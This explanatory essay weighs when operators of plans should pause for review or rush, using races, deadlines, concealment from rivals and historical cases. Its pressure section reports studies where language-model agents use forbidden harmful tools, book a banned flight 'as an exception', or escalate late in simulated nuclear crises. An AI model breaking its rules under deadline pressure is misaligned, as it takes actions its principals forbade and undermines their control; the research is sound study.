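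Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing projects were 2.6% less likely to be published and 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 21% fewer citations. The loser thus got about 44% of the pair's combined citations, whereas it would have got none in a winner-takes-all contest. Most of the citation gap came from the journal. Among papers in the same journals, the gap was only about 5%.

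Better teams may win more often, so the order of finish was not random. But Hill and Stein found that order hard to predict from the teams' experience and standing, and they adjusted for the differences they could observe.

Scientists on losing teams also received 17% fewer citations to their later work, and the effect was larger for novices (32%) than for veterans (13%). A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 66% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47%. A well-known laboratory therefore loses less by coming second, which makes a long review less risky for it.

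These teams had already finished when they lost, so they had little chance to respond. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. They took 1.3 years longer to get from data to deposit. They solved additional structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. This modest second-mover advantage offset part of the penalty for losing, but did not make losing better than winning.

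The results may not carry over to other contests. A protein's structure has one right answer, which should make the second paper less valuable, but that paper is still useful because it confirms an experimental result. Competing teams can also both receive citations, whereas they cannot both win the same patent or exclusive contract. Even in science, the figures cover only races in which both teams completed the work.

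Scientists expect to lose races much more often, and to lose more citations when they do, than the evidence suggests. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper. On average, the biologists put the chance of losing a race before publication at 25%, while the archive suggests about 3%. They expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, but Hill and Stein measured a gap of 21%.

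Errors of this size could change the decision in the running example, in which a sound plan gains 100 and a review that finds 20% of flaws is worth 11.2. An operator who shares the scientists' beliefs expects a 25% chance of coming second and a gain of only 41 if it does. Pausing then looks worth 19.4, slightly less than the 20 from acting at once, so the operator skips the review. With the measured figures, a 3% chance and a gain of 79, the same pause is worth 30.7. This calculation treats citations as if they were profit, so it shows only how much the beliefs matter. An operator can give up a useful check because it overestimates a small threat. The scientists' fears may also affect their work, since Hill and Stein conclude in a companion paper that racing leads to hurried, lower-quality research.

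### Whether it matters who the rival is

People may also compete differently if they think their rival is a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, tested this with 1,395 participants. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points in steps of 5. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. A player who had bid 95 against 100 would lose 95 by giving up, but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105. Each pair played 30 rounds. The opponent was either another person or one of two AI agents, one trained to imitate people and the other to play well against them. Participants also received different descriptions of the opponent, all of them true, so Ferraz and Houf could separate the effect of the description from that of the opponent's play.

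Among people who were told nothing and faced a human, the median closing price was about 56 points. Telling participants that their opponent was or might be a human raised the price by 6.7 points, while telling them it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

The experiment has little direct bearing on rushing. It measures how much people will spend to win, and the players had no plan to check for hidden flaws. The descriptions had no detectable effect on how quickly people answered a rival's bid, but the estimates are imprecise, and the one for the human description is compatible with anything from 14% slower to 27% faster. Most of the change came from how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead, which is not much like deciding to skip a review. Participants responded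 more slowly when they actually faced an agent, but the agents also bid more slowly than people did.

At most, the result suggests that competitive pressure depends partly on how people imagine their rival. An operator told that the rival is a superior machine might give up early rather than hurry. Testing whether such an operator would also skip a review would require an experiment in which checking takes time and can reveal a mistake.

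### Checking to save time

A review can shorten a project if it stops people from building on a mistake, although every pause so far has delayed the finish. Suppose the first stage of a plan takes 10 weeks, the remaining stages take 30, and the chance of a flaw is again 20%. If nobody catches the flaw until the end, the operator has to repeat all 40 weeks. If a review catches it after the first stage, the operator repeats only those 10.

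A review that finds 80% of flaws saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 weeks on average. If the review takes two weeks, the project finishes 2.8 weeks sooner. A two-week review that finds only 20% of flaws saves 1.2 weeks, less than the time it takes, so the project finishes 0.8 weeks later.

The pause saves time on average, but four plans in five have no flaw, and for those it only adds a two-week delay. An operator that must beat a close rival may care more about its chance of finishing in 40 weeks than about its average time. The saving disappears if the operator would abandon a flawed plan instead of starting again.

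Evidence from business also supports this. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) compared eight microcomputer firms and found that the fastest teams used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. Firms that decided quickly in this way also performed better. But a comparison of eight firms in one industry cannot show that gathering information made the teams faster. Able managers might be both better informed and quicker, and a successful firm can afford better information systems. Much of the information was also a continuously updated view of the business, which managers could consult without stopping work.

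Research on software delivery has a similar limitation. In surveys by DORA, a Google research programme, teams that make changes in small batches have long tended to release faster and more reliably. In its 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower and less stable delivery, and DORA suggested that AI was leading developers to produce larger batches. In the 2025 report, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability. Small batches may well help, since a developer who changes a few lines knows where to look when something breaks. But having software that is easy to test could also explain why some teams both work in small batches and release quickly, and a survey cannot fully separate the two explanations. A stronger test would assign batch size at random and measure the time to a working release, including repairs.

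### When to rush and when to wait

Whether an operator should rush depends heavily on what it can still gain by finishing second. The earlier break-even chances of preemption, 53% and 22%, are for the case where the rival takes everything. Suppose instead that an operator with a sound plan still gains something if it finishes second, while a flawed plan that goes through still loses 300. The table shows how likely preemption must be before acting at once becomes the better choice. In the last column, the operator has the poor review but can also watch the rival, whose results reveal half of the flaws that the review missed.

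| Gain from a sound plan that finishes second | Review finds 80% of flaws | Review finds 20% | Review finds 20%, rival's results visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the 20 already spent is lost | 53% | 22% | 22% |
| 25 | 75% | 22% | 30% |
| 50 | pausing is always better | 28% | 64% |
| 79 | pausing is always better | 67% | pausing is always better |

Even if the rival is certain to go first, a second prize of 44 is enough to make pausing worthwhile with the good review, but the prize has to be about 86 with only the poor review. If the second prize is 25, an operator with only the poor review would do better to give up once the rival had won, so its limit stays at 22%.

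Second place is worth more when a follower can copy the leader's methods cheaply. If a follower would gain 50 at full cost but saves 20 by copying, it gains 70. When the saving is so large that second place is worth more than first, operators have no reason to rush, but they may then end up in the standoff that Dai and colleagues describe. Patents and exclusive contracts make second place worth less, because they can leave a follower with nothing even if copying is cheap.

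A leader's visible results help a follower most when their plans share the same flaws, which is likely if both operators used the same AI model. The leader's failure is then a strong warning, but it must come before the follower takes its own irreversible step. For example, a follower who relied on the drug bitopertin's promising eight-week results would have made the same mistake as the leader.

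## Opportunities that expire while a plan is under review

An opportunity can disappear even when nobody else wants it. Suppose a government will subsidise the factory from the earlier example only if the building is ready by the end of June. The operator knows the deadline and can plan backwards from it. But the owner of the site may withdraw her offer any day, and the operator can only estimate how likely that is. Even if the subsidy and the site remain available, the plan may become outdated during the review, for example because the price of steel rises and the chosen design is no longer the cheapest.

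The harm from delay depends on how the opportunity expires. When the deadline is known, a review does no harm if it finishes in time, but the whole opportunity is lost if it runs over. When the opportunity could end at any moment, each day of review carries a small risk of losing it. A plan that has gone stale can be worse than a missed opportunity, because the operator can still carry it out.

### Which reviews to keep before a deadline

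Suppose a plan has four stages of 3 days each, with a 2-day review between stages. The work takes 12 days and the three reviews take 6, so the plan takes 18 days. If the opportunity expires after 16 days, the operator has to drop one review.

The plan in the running example has a gain of 100, a loss of 300 and a 20% chance of a flaw. Stages 1 and 2 are easy to undo, so each adds only 20 to a flawed plan's loss. Stages 3 and 4 are hard to undo and add 130 each. The first review has little evidence and finds 20% of flaws. The second and third each find 80% of the flaws that remain.

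| Reviews kept | Total time | Average loss if the plan is flawed | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 300 | 20 |
| Before stage 3 | 14 days | 92 | 61.6 |
| Before stages 2 and 4 | 16 days | 161 | 47.8 |
| Before stages 2 and 3 | 16 days | 78 | 64.5 |
| Before stages 3 and 4 | 16 days | 71 | 65.8 |
| All three | 18 days | 61 | 67.8, but too late |

The best two reviews to keep are those directly before the two stages that are hard to undo. The review before stage 3 matters most, because stopping there costs 40, while stopping one stage later costs 170. Keeping only this review is better than keeping the other two. If the first review could also find 80% of flaws, the best pair would be the reviews before stages 2 and 3, because stopping before stage 2 costs even less.

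Two reviews take up all 16 days, so the opportunity would expire if a single delivery were late. The second review adds only 4.2 to the plan's value. If the chance of running a day or two late is above about 6%, the operator is better off with one review and two spare days.

Now suppose AI systems do the work ten times faster, while the reviews take as long as before. The four stages take 1.2 days and the whole plan takes 7.2, so all three reviews fit easily. But the reviews now take up 83% of the time instead of 33%. Dropping them would let an operator finish six times as fast, compared with 1.5 times before. If the work were a hundred times faster, an operator who dropped the reviews would finish 51 times as fast.

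Faster work therefore leaves more time for reviews before a fixed deadline, but makes them look more wasteful. It helps only if the deadline doesn't move closer as work speeds up. A subsidy that ends in June will end then however quickly anyone builds, but a gap between two market prices lasts only until some trader closes it, so it closes sooner if every trader uses faster AI systems. If the 16-day window also shrank tenfold, to 1.6 days, the operator would not have time for even one 2-day review, unless the reviewers could work while the next stage was running.

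### Windows that close without warning

If an opportunity expires at random but at a steady average rate, the earlier calculation for rivals' arrivals applies, except that no agreement with a competitor can lower the rate. The work also takes time, so the opportunity may expire even if the operator never pauses.

Suppose the operator neither gains nor loses anything if the window closes before the last stage ends. With the values in the table, all three reviews are worth having if the window stays open for more than about 65 days on average. Two are best if the average is between 31 and 65 days, and one is best if it is between 2 and 31 days. No review is best only if the average is below about two days. With an average that short, the chance of completing 12 days of work is well below 1%, so the plan is hardly worth starting.

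These limits stay the same when AI makes the work ten times faster, because each review still adds two days and the same risk that the window will close. Skipping the reviews now makes the operator six times faster, but that figure is misleading because it saves the same six days as before. Faster work does make much shorter windows worth pursuing. With only 1.2 days of work, an operator has about an even chance of using a window that closes after two days on average, and it is then reasonable to consider going ahead without a review.

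An operator can sometimes replace a random window with a known one. For example, the site's owner might promise to hold her offer open for three weeks in return for a fee. Such a promise could be quite valuable, because the chance of completing the 18-day plan is only 55% when the average window is 30 days.

### Plans that go stale

Suppose events during the pause ruin a share g of the sound plans, and the review fails to notice. Each ruined plan now loses 300 instead of gaining 100, so the value of the pause falls by 0.8 × g × 400 = 320g. The good review from the first section was worth 44.8, so its benefit is gone once g reaches 14%. For the poor review, worth 11.2, the limit is 3.5%. The corresponding limits for a rival who takes the whole prize were 53% and 22%. An unnoticed change is much more damaging than a lost opportunity because the operator goes ahead and suffers the full loss.

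Skipping reviews does not keep a plan current, however. If nobody reviews or updates the four-stage plan, stage 4 begins on day 9 with information that is nine days old. With all three reviews, stage 4 begins on day 15, but the information is only two days old if the last review starts by checking the current state of the site and prices and the planners revise the plan accordingly. A pause makes a plan more out of date only if the reviewers compare the results with the original plan without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

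### AI agents in a world that keeps moving

Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the agent thinks, so they miss the harm that delay can do. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured that harm with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks across six types of computer game. While a model decides on a move, the game continues under the previous command. The time from an observation to the resulting move is called the move's "action age". In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model looked at the board. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds, so it had already moved down when the turn took effect, and it hit a fatal obstacle.

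Pan and colleagues compared two models on six games. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per answer, and Jev took half a second. Jev is a decision model, which scores a list of permitted choices without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each answer. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Jev averaged 13.51.

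Speed alone was not enough either. The fastest of the 13 models answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. The highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62, which is still poor. Jev did worse in five of the six games when they kept running. The exception was a game in which the player flaps a bird's wings to steer it between pipes. In that game the model schedules its flaps in advance, which Pan and colleagues suggest may have protected it from delay, though they did not test this separately.

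They then looked for a way to use slow reasoning without pausing live play. GPT-6.1-sol taught Jev between games. It studied Jev's failures, went back to saved moments, and tried different moves with the clock paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tried these at full speed, and the teacher revised them. The researchers adopted new instructions for a game only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the final test had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models, although some of those models did worse in particular games.

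The teacher's practice was essential. When the teacher wrote instructions after only reading the records of failed games, Jev's average did not improve (13.08). When the teacher tried out its own corrections but Jev did not practise with the drafts, the average was 14.14. With both, it reached 19.35 after one round. Balepur and colleagues found that people judge plans poorly on paper. Similarly, the teacher, a much stronger model, gained little from reading about failures until it could test its remedies.

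Operators may therefore need to do the slow thinking before an opportunity arises. Engineers could decide months ahead which readings from the factory site would make them stop, then apply those rules within an hour. But most large plans happen only once, so the engineers couldn't replay the same moment many times, as Jev's teacher could. They would need a good simulation or experience from similar projects, and even then their rules might not cover the flaw that appears.

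The best balance between speed and quality also depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models of different sizes in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated high-frequency trading. They also made models faster by storing some of their numbers less precisely, which makes the answers worse. In both settings, results improved as the agents became faster, peaked at an intermediate speed, and then fell as their decisions got worse. Speed mattered more in the fighting game, where a simple move at the right moment often won and agents that answered 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. In trading, small models often misread price patterns, and these mistakes cancelled out their speed advantage.

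The trading result depends partly on how Kang and colleagues designed the simulation. They used real historical prices but made the trading advantage shrink linearly with the agent's response time. With a steeper decline, faster and cruder models would have done better. The experiment shows that an intermediate balance of speed and quality can be best, but it doesn't establish what that balance is in a real market.

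Delay can also cancel the benefits of working together. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *ROAR*, a shooting game they built in which up to four agents play at once and play continues while each agent thinks. All five models did worse under these conditions when they had to cooperate, for example to collect coins while avoiding gunfire. In competitive games, the stronger models' lead over the weaker ones sometimes shrank. Putting one controller in charge of the whole team and giving agents more elaborate reasoning procedures added delay, which could offset the improvement in coordination and reasoning.

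Opportunities that expire during review are a potential problem for Drexler's open agency, in which a plan passes between planners, critics and monitors. A delay of a few seconds at each handover would matter in a gunfight but not when building a factory.

Fast models are also much less capable in longer tasks. *System1-Arena*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes 138 interactive environments, from web shopping to driving, only some of which keep changing while the model decides. The best large language model succeeded in 32.9% of the long tasks, while none of the four small decision models succeeded in more than 3.1%. An operator who replaced a slow planner with a fast one to meet a deadline could lose more from the drop in capability than they gained from the time saved.

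All these experiments measure seconds of thinking time, mostly in games and simulated trading. Nobody in them spends days examining the results of a completed stage, so any conclusion about review pauses is an inference. The effect of a delay probably depends on how much the world changes during it. A snake in a game can die in under a second, while a building site may look the same after two days. Mistakes in the games also do little damage. Pan and colleagues score the furthest point a player reaches, so a crash prevents further progress but takes away nothing already earned. A plan that can lose three times what it stands to gain justifies much more caution.

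### What a deadline does to the agent

A review uses up spare time, so the agent that carries out the next stage may have to hurry. In the 16-day plan with reviews before stages 3 and 4, the agent begins stage 4 with three days of work and three days left. Without any reviews, it would have had seven days left. The reviews therefore leave no slack in the least reversible stages, which they are meant to protect. This is dangerous if agents are more likely to break rules when time is short.

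*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether pressure has this effect. The researchers gave 12 language models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in settings where an AI system could copy itself or gain power. In each job, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always failed, with an error message that blamed the underlying system. If the agent did not use the harmful tool, the researchers sent it up to 12 increasingly urgent messages.

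The models used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of cases without these messages and 46.9% with them. The rates differed widely between models, rising from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models almost always answered correctly that they were not.

Deadlines were one of six kinds of pressure. In these messages, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, the predicted losses grew, and the senders became more senior. The models used the harmful tool in 46.4% of the cases with time pressure. This was similar to the averages for the other five kinds, which included financial losses, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent, and ranged from 42.8% to 49.0%.

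This similarity may also mean that the messages' content mattered less than it seems. An agent under no pressure had at most 12 turns in which to misbehave, while one that received all the messages had up to 156, and a single use of the harmful tool at any point counted as misuse. Some of the increase could come from having more chances while the safe tool kept failing. On average, 35% of a model's misuse happened before any message arrived, and another 23% came at the first and mildest message. Sending neutral reminders at the same intervals would show how much the urgency itself added.

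The agents could also declare that they could not complete the task safely, and did so at about 20% of the pressure levels on average. This is the response an operator should want, because it creates a pause when something has gone wrong. Its frequency varied widely between models, with GPT-4o giving up at 52% of the levels and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5%. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the differences between types of behaviour are more informative than the individual rates.

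*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents on more ordinary tasks, such as planning trips, browsing websites and calling software tools, and on a medical scenario. The researchers set strict rules, then made the user's goal hard or impossible to reach without breaking them. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without a plane. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the signs of urgency, the agent facing the same problem explained that no permitted route was available.

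Across these tasks, GPT-4o followed 71% of the rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. It also achieved its goals more often under high pressure, 69% of the time instead of 61%, which fits the idea that it was breaking rules to achieve its goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from following 69% of the rules to 47%, but it also achieved fewer of its goals, so the explanation fits that model less well. The study mixes deadlines with small budgets, failing tools and emotional users. It shows that agents follow fewer rules under combined pressure, but only the Tokyo case gives much evidence about urgency in particular.

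Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models invent more sophisticated excuses. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only five models and another language model judged the excuses. The two models that declined most, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also followed the most rules to begin with. Even under high pressure, they followed more of the rules than the three weaker models did under low pressure.

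The remedies they tested had modest effects. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help, and the model satisfied 53% of the rules under high pressure. Having a separate program check the plan against the rules before execution improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests. They also tried keeping signs of urgency and failure away from the part of the system that makes the plan. This raised the share of rules Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied under high pressure from 47% to 56%, but GPT-4o's share only from 55% to 56%. An operator could apply the same idea by not telling an agent about the deadline, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left may also plan badly.

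In a follow-up, *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) describes pressure as the work still required divided by the resources left, with an extra factor for the user's urgency. Leaving urgency aside, the agent's ratio at the start of stage 4 is 3/7 without reviews and 3/3 with two. If a one-day delay then occurs in the two-review case and the work still takes three days, the ratio becomes 3/2 and the agent can no longer finish on time. The formula is useful for thinking about slack, but it is not a tested law, and Jiang and colleagues call their equations conceptual. They support it with the same headline figures as the earlier paper, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

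Deadlines may also make an agent's earlier behaviour a poor guide to what it will do next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, nine without an explicit deadline and 12 with one. Payne ranked the possible actions on a scale that ends at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. GPT-5.2's most aggressive action in each game had a median score of 175 without a deadline, around the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

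GPT-5.2's earlier restraint often led its opponents to predict more of it. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just predicted a conventional attack. A simulated accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

These results come from few games, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios. A scenario about the survival of a regime may provoke more aggression than one about an alliance, whatever the time limit. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likely cause. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline against other models, so for that model this explanation is plausible but far from certain.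 The games tested aggression towards an enemy, which is different from skipping a safety rule to finish a job.

A review after stage 2 shows how the agent behaves when it has time to spare, but the agent might behave differently in stage 4, which may be the first stage in which it is short of time. Before relying on a good record from the early stages, the operator could run the agent through a simulation of the last stage with too little time to finish, and see whether it stops and asks for help or breaks a rule.

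## How visible steps give a plan away

Rivals in a race already want the prize, but often nobody else is interested in what an operator is pursuing until the operator's own work attracts attention. Suppose the factory will eventually need an access road across a neighbour's field. If the neighbour works this out early, she can double her price or sell the field to a competitor.

A visible step shows others what the operator intends, and the pause after it gives them time to respond. Either may be harmless without the other. A neighbour who understands the plan only an hour before the sale closes can do little about it, and a long pause doesn't help a neighbour who never notices the plan.

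### How quickly a rival works it out

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator is pursuing a certain plan. Each visible step is four times as likely if the plan is real as it is if the operator is doing something else. By Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the odds by four. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 4 to 19, 16 to 19 and 64 to 19, so the rival's belief rises from 5% to 17%, 46% and 77%. If the rival responds once its belief passes 50%, it will do so after the third step.

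The 50% threshold depends on how much the rival loses by responding. If it loses 10 by responding but avoids a loss of 20 when the plan is real, it should respond when the probability that the plan is real is above 10/20, or 50%. If it loses only 2 by responding, the threshold is 10%, and a single step is enough to make it respond.

The operator can delay this moment by starting with steps that have many possible purposes. For example, it could lease land, which could be for almost anything, before it orders a furnace that is only useful for making one alloy. The table compares three sequences for a four-step plan. All three give the rival the same total evidence, so it always ends up 93% confident.

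| How much likelier each step is if the plan is real | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 17% | 46% | 77% | 93% |
| 2, 2, 4, 16 (ambiguous steps first) | 10% | 17% | 46% | 93% |
| 16, 4, 2, 2 (telling steps first) | 46% | 77% | 87% | 93% |

The rival passes 50% halfway through the plan if the revealing steps come first, but only once the plan is complete if the ambiguous steps come first.

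But ambiguous steps may teach the operator little about its plan. After clearing a field, the operator still doesn't know whether a new way of firming up the ground will work. It can find out from the test plots, but any engineer who sees them can guess what they are for. An operator that postpones the steps that reveal its plan may therefore also postpone the execution feedback it most needs.

The calculation assumes that each step provides new evidence, which is often wrong. If a company that clears land nearly always pours concrete next, whatever it is building, the concrete provides no new evidence and the rival's belief should stay at 17%. A rival who overlooks this will respond to plans that do not exist. Even when the calculation is right, a rival who responds at 77% is mistaken almost one time in four.

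### How much time a pause gives

In the four-stage plan from the previous section, pausing for review can give a rival enough time to block the plan. Each stage takes 3 days and each review takes 2. Suppose each step becomes visible when its stage ends, each reveals equally much about the plan, and a rival needs 4 days to block it. The rival becomes convinced after stage 3. If the operator holds a review before stage 4, the rival has 5 days left, which is enough to stop the plan. Without that review, the rival has only 3 days, which is too few.

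The review before stage 3 does not have this problem, because the rival's belief is still only 46% at that point. It is also more valuable than the review before stage 4, which only raises the plan's value from 61.6 to 65.8 when added. If a rival blocks the plan during the two extra days the later review takes, the operator loses the 170 already committed. A 2% chance that such a rival is watching is enough to make the later review a bad idea.

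An operator who fears exposure should therefore do its most careful checking before the step that reveals the plan, then finish quickly. Finishing quickly is dangerous if that step is also the first real test of the plan. It also doesn't help if a rival needs less than three days to respond, and it is unnecessary if the rival needs more than five.

The pause for review matters more with faster AI systems because it makes up more of a rival's time to respond. If the work takes a tenth of the time and the review still takes two days, a rival convinced after stage 3 has 2.3 days to respond with the review and 0.3 days without it.

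### Hiding among other traders

Economists have studied this problem most closely in financial markets, where a large order suggests that the trader has private information. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who alone knows what an asset will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers take the other side of every trade, but they see only the combined order and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that order.

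Suppose the asset is worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise traders' combined orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Under Kyle's formulas for a single round of trading, the insider buys 100 shares for each point by which the true value exceeds 100, and the market makers raise the price by 0.5 for every 100 shares of net demand. An insider who knows that the asset is worth 110 therefore buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of 105, for an expected gain of 5,000. Her order gives away half of her information, in the sense that it halves the variance of the market makers' estimate.

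If the informed trader can trade continuously, she splits the purchase into many tiny orders and her expected gain doubles to 10,000. She buys the first shares cheaply and pays more only as the price climbs. At any moment the noise traders' orders are much larger than hers, but only hers keep pushing the price in the same direction. By the close, the price reflects everything she knew.

Splitting the order thus delays discovery but doesn't prevent it, and the insider gains nothing unless noise traders are also trading. If they trade twice as much, she also trades twice as much and earns twice the profit, while the price reveals no more than before.

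Ordinary business can provide similar cover for an AI-generated plan. A developer who leases land every month can lease one more plot without anyone noticing, but a software company's first land lease stands out. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Shares are interchangeable, but the stages of a plan differ, and some are unmistakable however small they are. Kyle's insider also has no competitor with the same information, whereas an operator whose rival could obtain the same plan from the same AI model has less reason to go slowly. The most important difference is that Kyle's insider knows the asset's value from the start, so she can hide her information by trading in small lots but learns nothing from doing so.

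Small steps are much less safe once others know that a trader has to continue. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) show in *Predatory Trading* that when one trader needs to sell, others sell too and buy back afterwards. The price falls too far and then recovers, and the distressed trader receives less.

Suppose a fund must sell 400 shares. The price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for every 100 shares sold, so the fund sells its four lots of 100 at 99, 98, 97 and 96, for a total of 39,000. If another trader knows about the sale and sells 200 shares first, at 99 and 98, the fund gets 97, 96, 95 and 94, or 38,200. The other trader then buys 200 shares back at 95 and 96 and makes 600.

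The fund suffers because others know it cannot stop. After stage 3 of the four-stage plan, an operator is in a similar position. Stopping would lose it 170 and finishing a sound plan would gain it 100, so it would pay up to 270 extra rather than stop. A machinery supplier who knows this could charge far more than the machines are worth. The operator can protect itself by agreeing the price before stage 3, when it would still lose little by stopping, but asking for quotations may reveal the plan.

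### When to spend a surprise

Governments face a similar choice when they hold a secret advantage, such as a cracked enemy code, because using it may reveal that they have it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asks when to take that risk and when to save the advantage for something more important. He illustrates the answer with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll can expect to win $7. One who waits for a three or higher can expect to win $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3 on average.

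Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret weaknesses in computer systems. They call the chance that a secret survives being used its stealth, S, and the chance that it survives a period without use its persistence, P. If the owner acts whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, the secret is worth

Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Here s is the current stakes, G(T) is the average gain when the owner acts, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9, treat all stakes from 1 to 6 as equally likely, and assume that using the secret halves its chance of surviving. With a persistence of 10%, the owner should act at once whatever the stakes. With 80% it should wait for stakes of at least 3, and with 100% for at least 4. Greater stealth lowers the threshold, because using the secret is then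 less likely to destroy it.

An operator can think of a plan's secrecy in the same way. Unlike a private simulation, a visible trial uses up some of that secrecy. If the plan will probably leak within weeks anyway, the operator loses little by running the trial now. If it will stay secret, it makes sense to do more private checking before the first visible step. The model fits imperfectly because it assumes that the owner knows what is at stake each time, whereas an operator cannot know in advance how much a trial will reveal about the plan's flaws.

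Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that did not destroy them, and it hid the change from the control panel. It went undetected for 17 months. Splitting the attack into small steps concealed it because each step looked like wear and tear, much as Kyle's insider conceals a purchase by splitting it up.

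They say the model predicts early use of the worm, because the stakes were high and it relied on several software flaws that others might soon find. They say high stakes also explain why the model predicts Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had little stealth. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because any quick attack is easy to explain when the stakes are judged after the event.

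Axelrod also warns in his original paper that leaders may be most confident they can predict an opponent when the stakes become large, which is when an opponent with a surprise in reserve is most likely to use it. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise and deception. A rival that relies on AI systems to monitor its competitors could be similarly overconfident if it takes the absence of alarming steps as proof that nobody has a plan.

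### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed the Soviet Union secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the staged plan became recognisable before it was complete. An intelligence memorandum in the CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962* describes tents, vehicles and canvas-covered trailers about the size of those that carried Soviet ballistic missiles. Analysts could not find a storage site for nuclear warheads, but there were few innocent explanations for the trailers. Speed had helped the Soviets keep the visible phase short. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, President Kennedy's advisers blamed the pace of construction when they asked why they had not known earlier.

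The Americans then had to decide how much of their own response to reveal. At a meeting on 16 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said surprise would be essential but would work only once, so a blockade should follow immediately. Kennedy asked for enough reconnaissance flights to photograph the whole island.

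For the next few days the government deliberated in secret. On the 16th Kennedy kept to his announced schedule, including a formal lunch, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Such a routine gives the same cover as Kyle's noise traders. On 20 October the CIA reported that eight medium-range missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which the government called a quarantine, and kept the air strike in reserve, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*. He announced the blockade on 22 October.

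During the days of secrecy, the Americans learned more about what they faced. Further flights found sites for longer-range missiles, and by 23 October photographs covered 97% of the island. A strike on the first day would have missed any site they had not yet found.

Carrying out the quarantine then gave Washington information that it could not have got by deliberating. By 25 October most of the Soviet ships had turned off their course for Cuba, according to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The navy let a tanker through after its crew reported that it carried only oil. These were signs that Moscow wanted to avoid a clash at sea, and each encounter could end without a shot. But this first stage had only stopped deliveries, not removed the missiles already in Cuba, and according to the same note the Soviets still wanted the quarantine lifted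 while those missiles stayed.

The delay also made the air strike less attractive. The speech ended any chance of surprise, and construction at the missile sites continued quickly. Each missile that became operational made a nuclear reply to a strike more likely.

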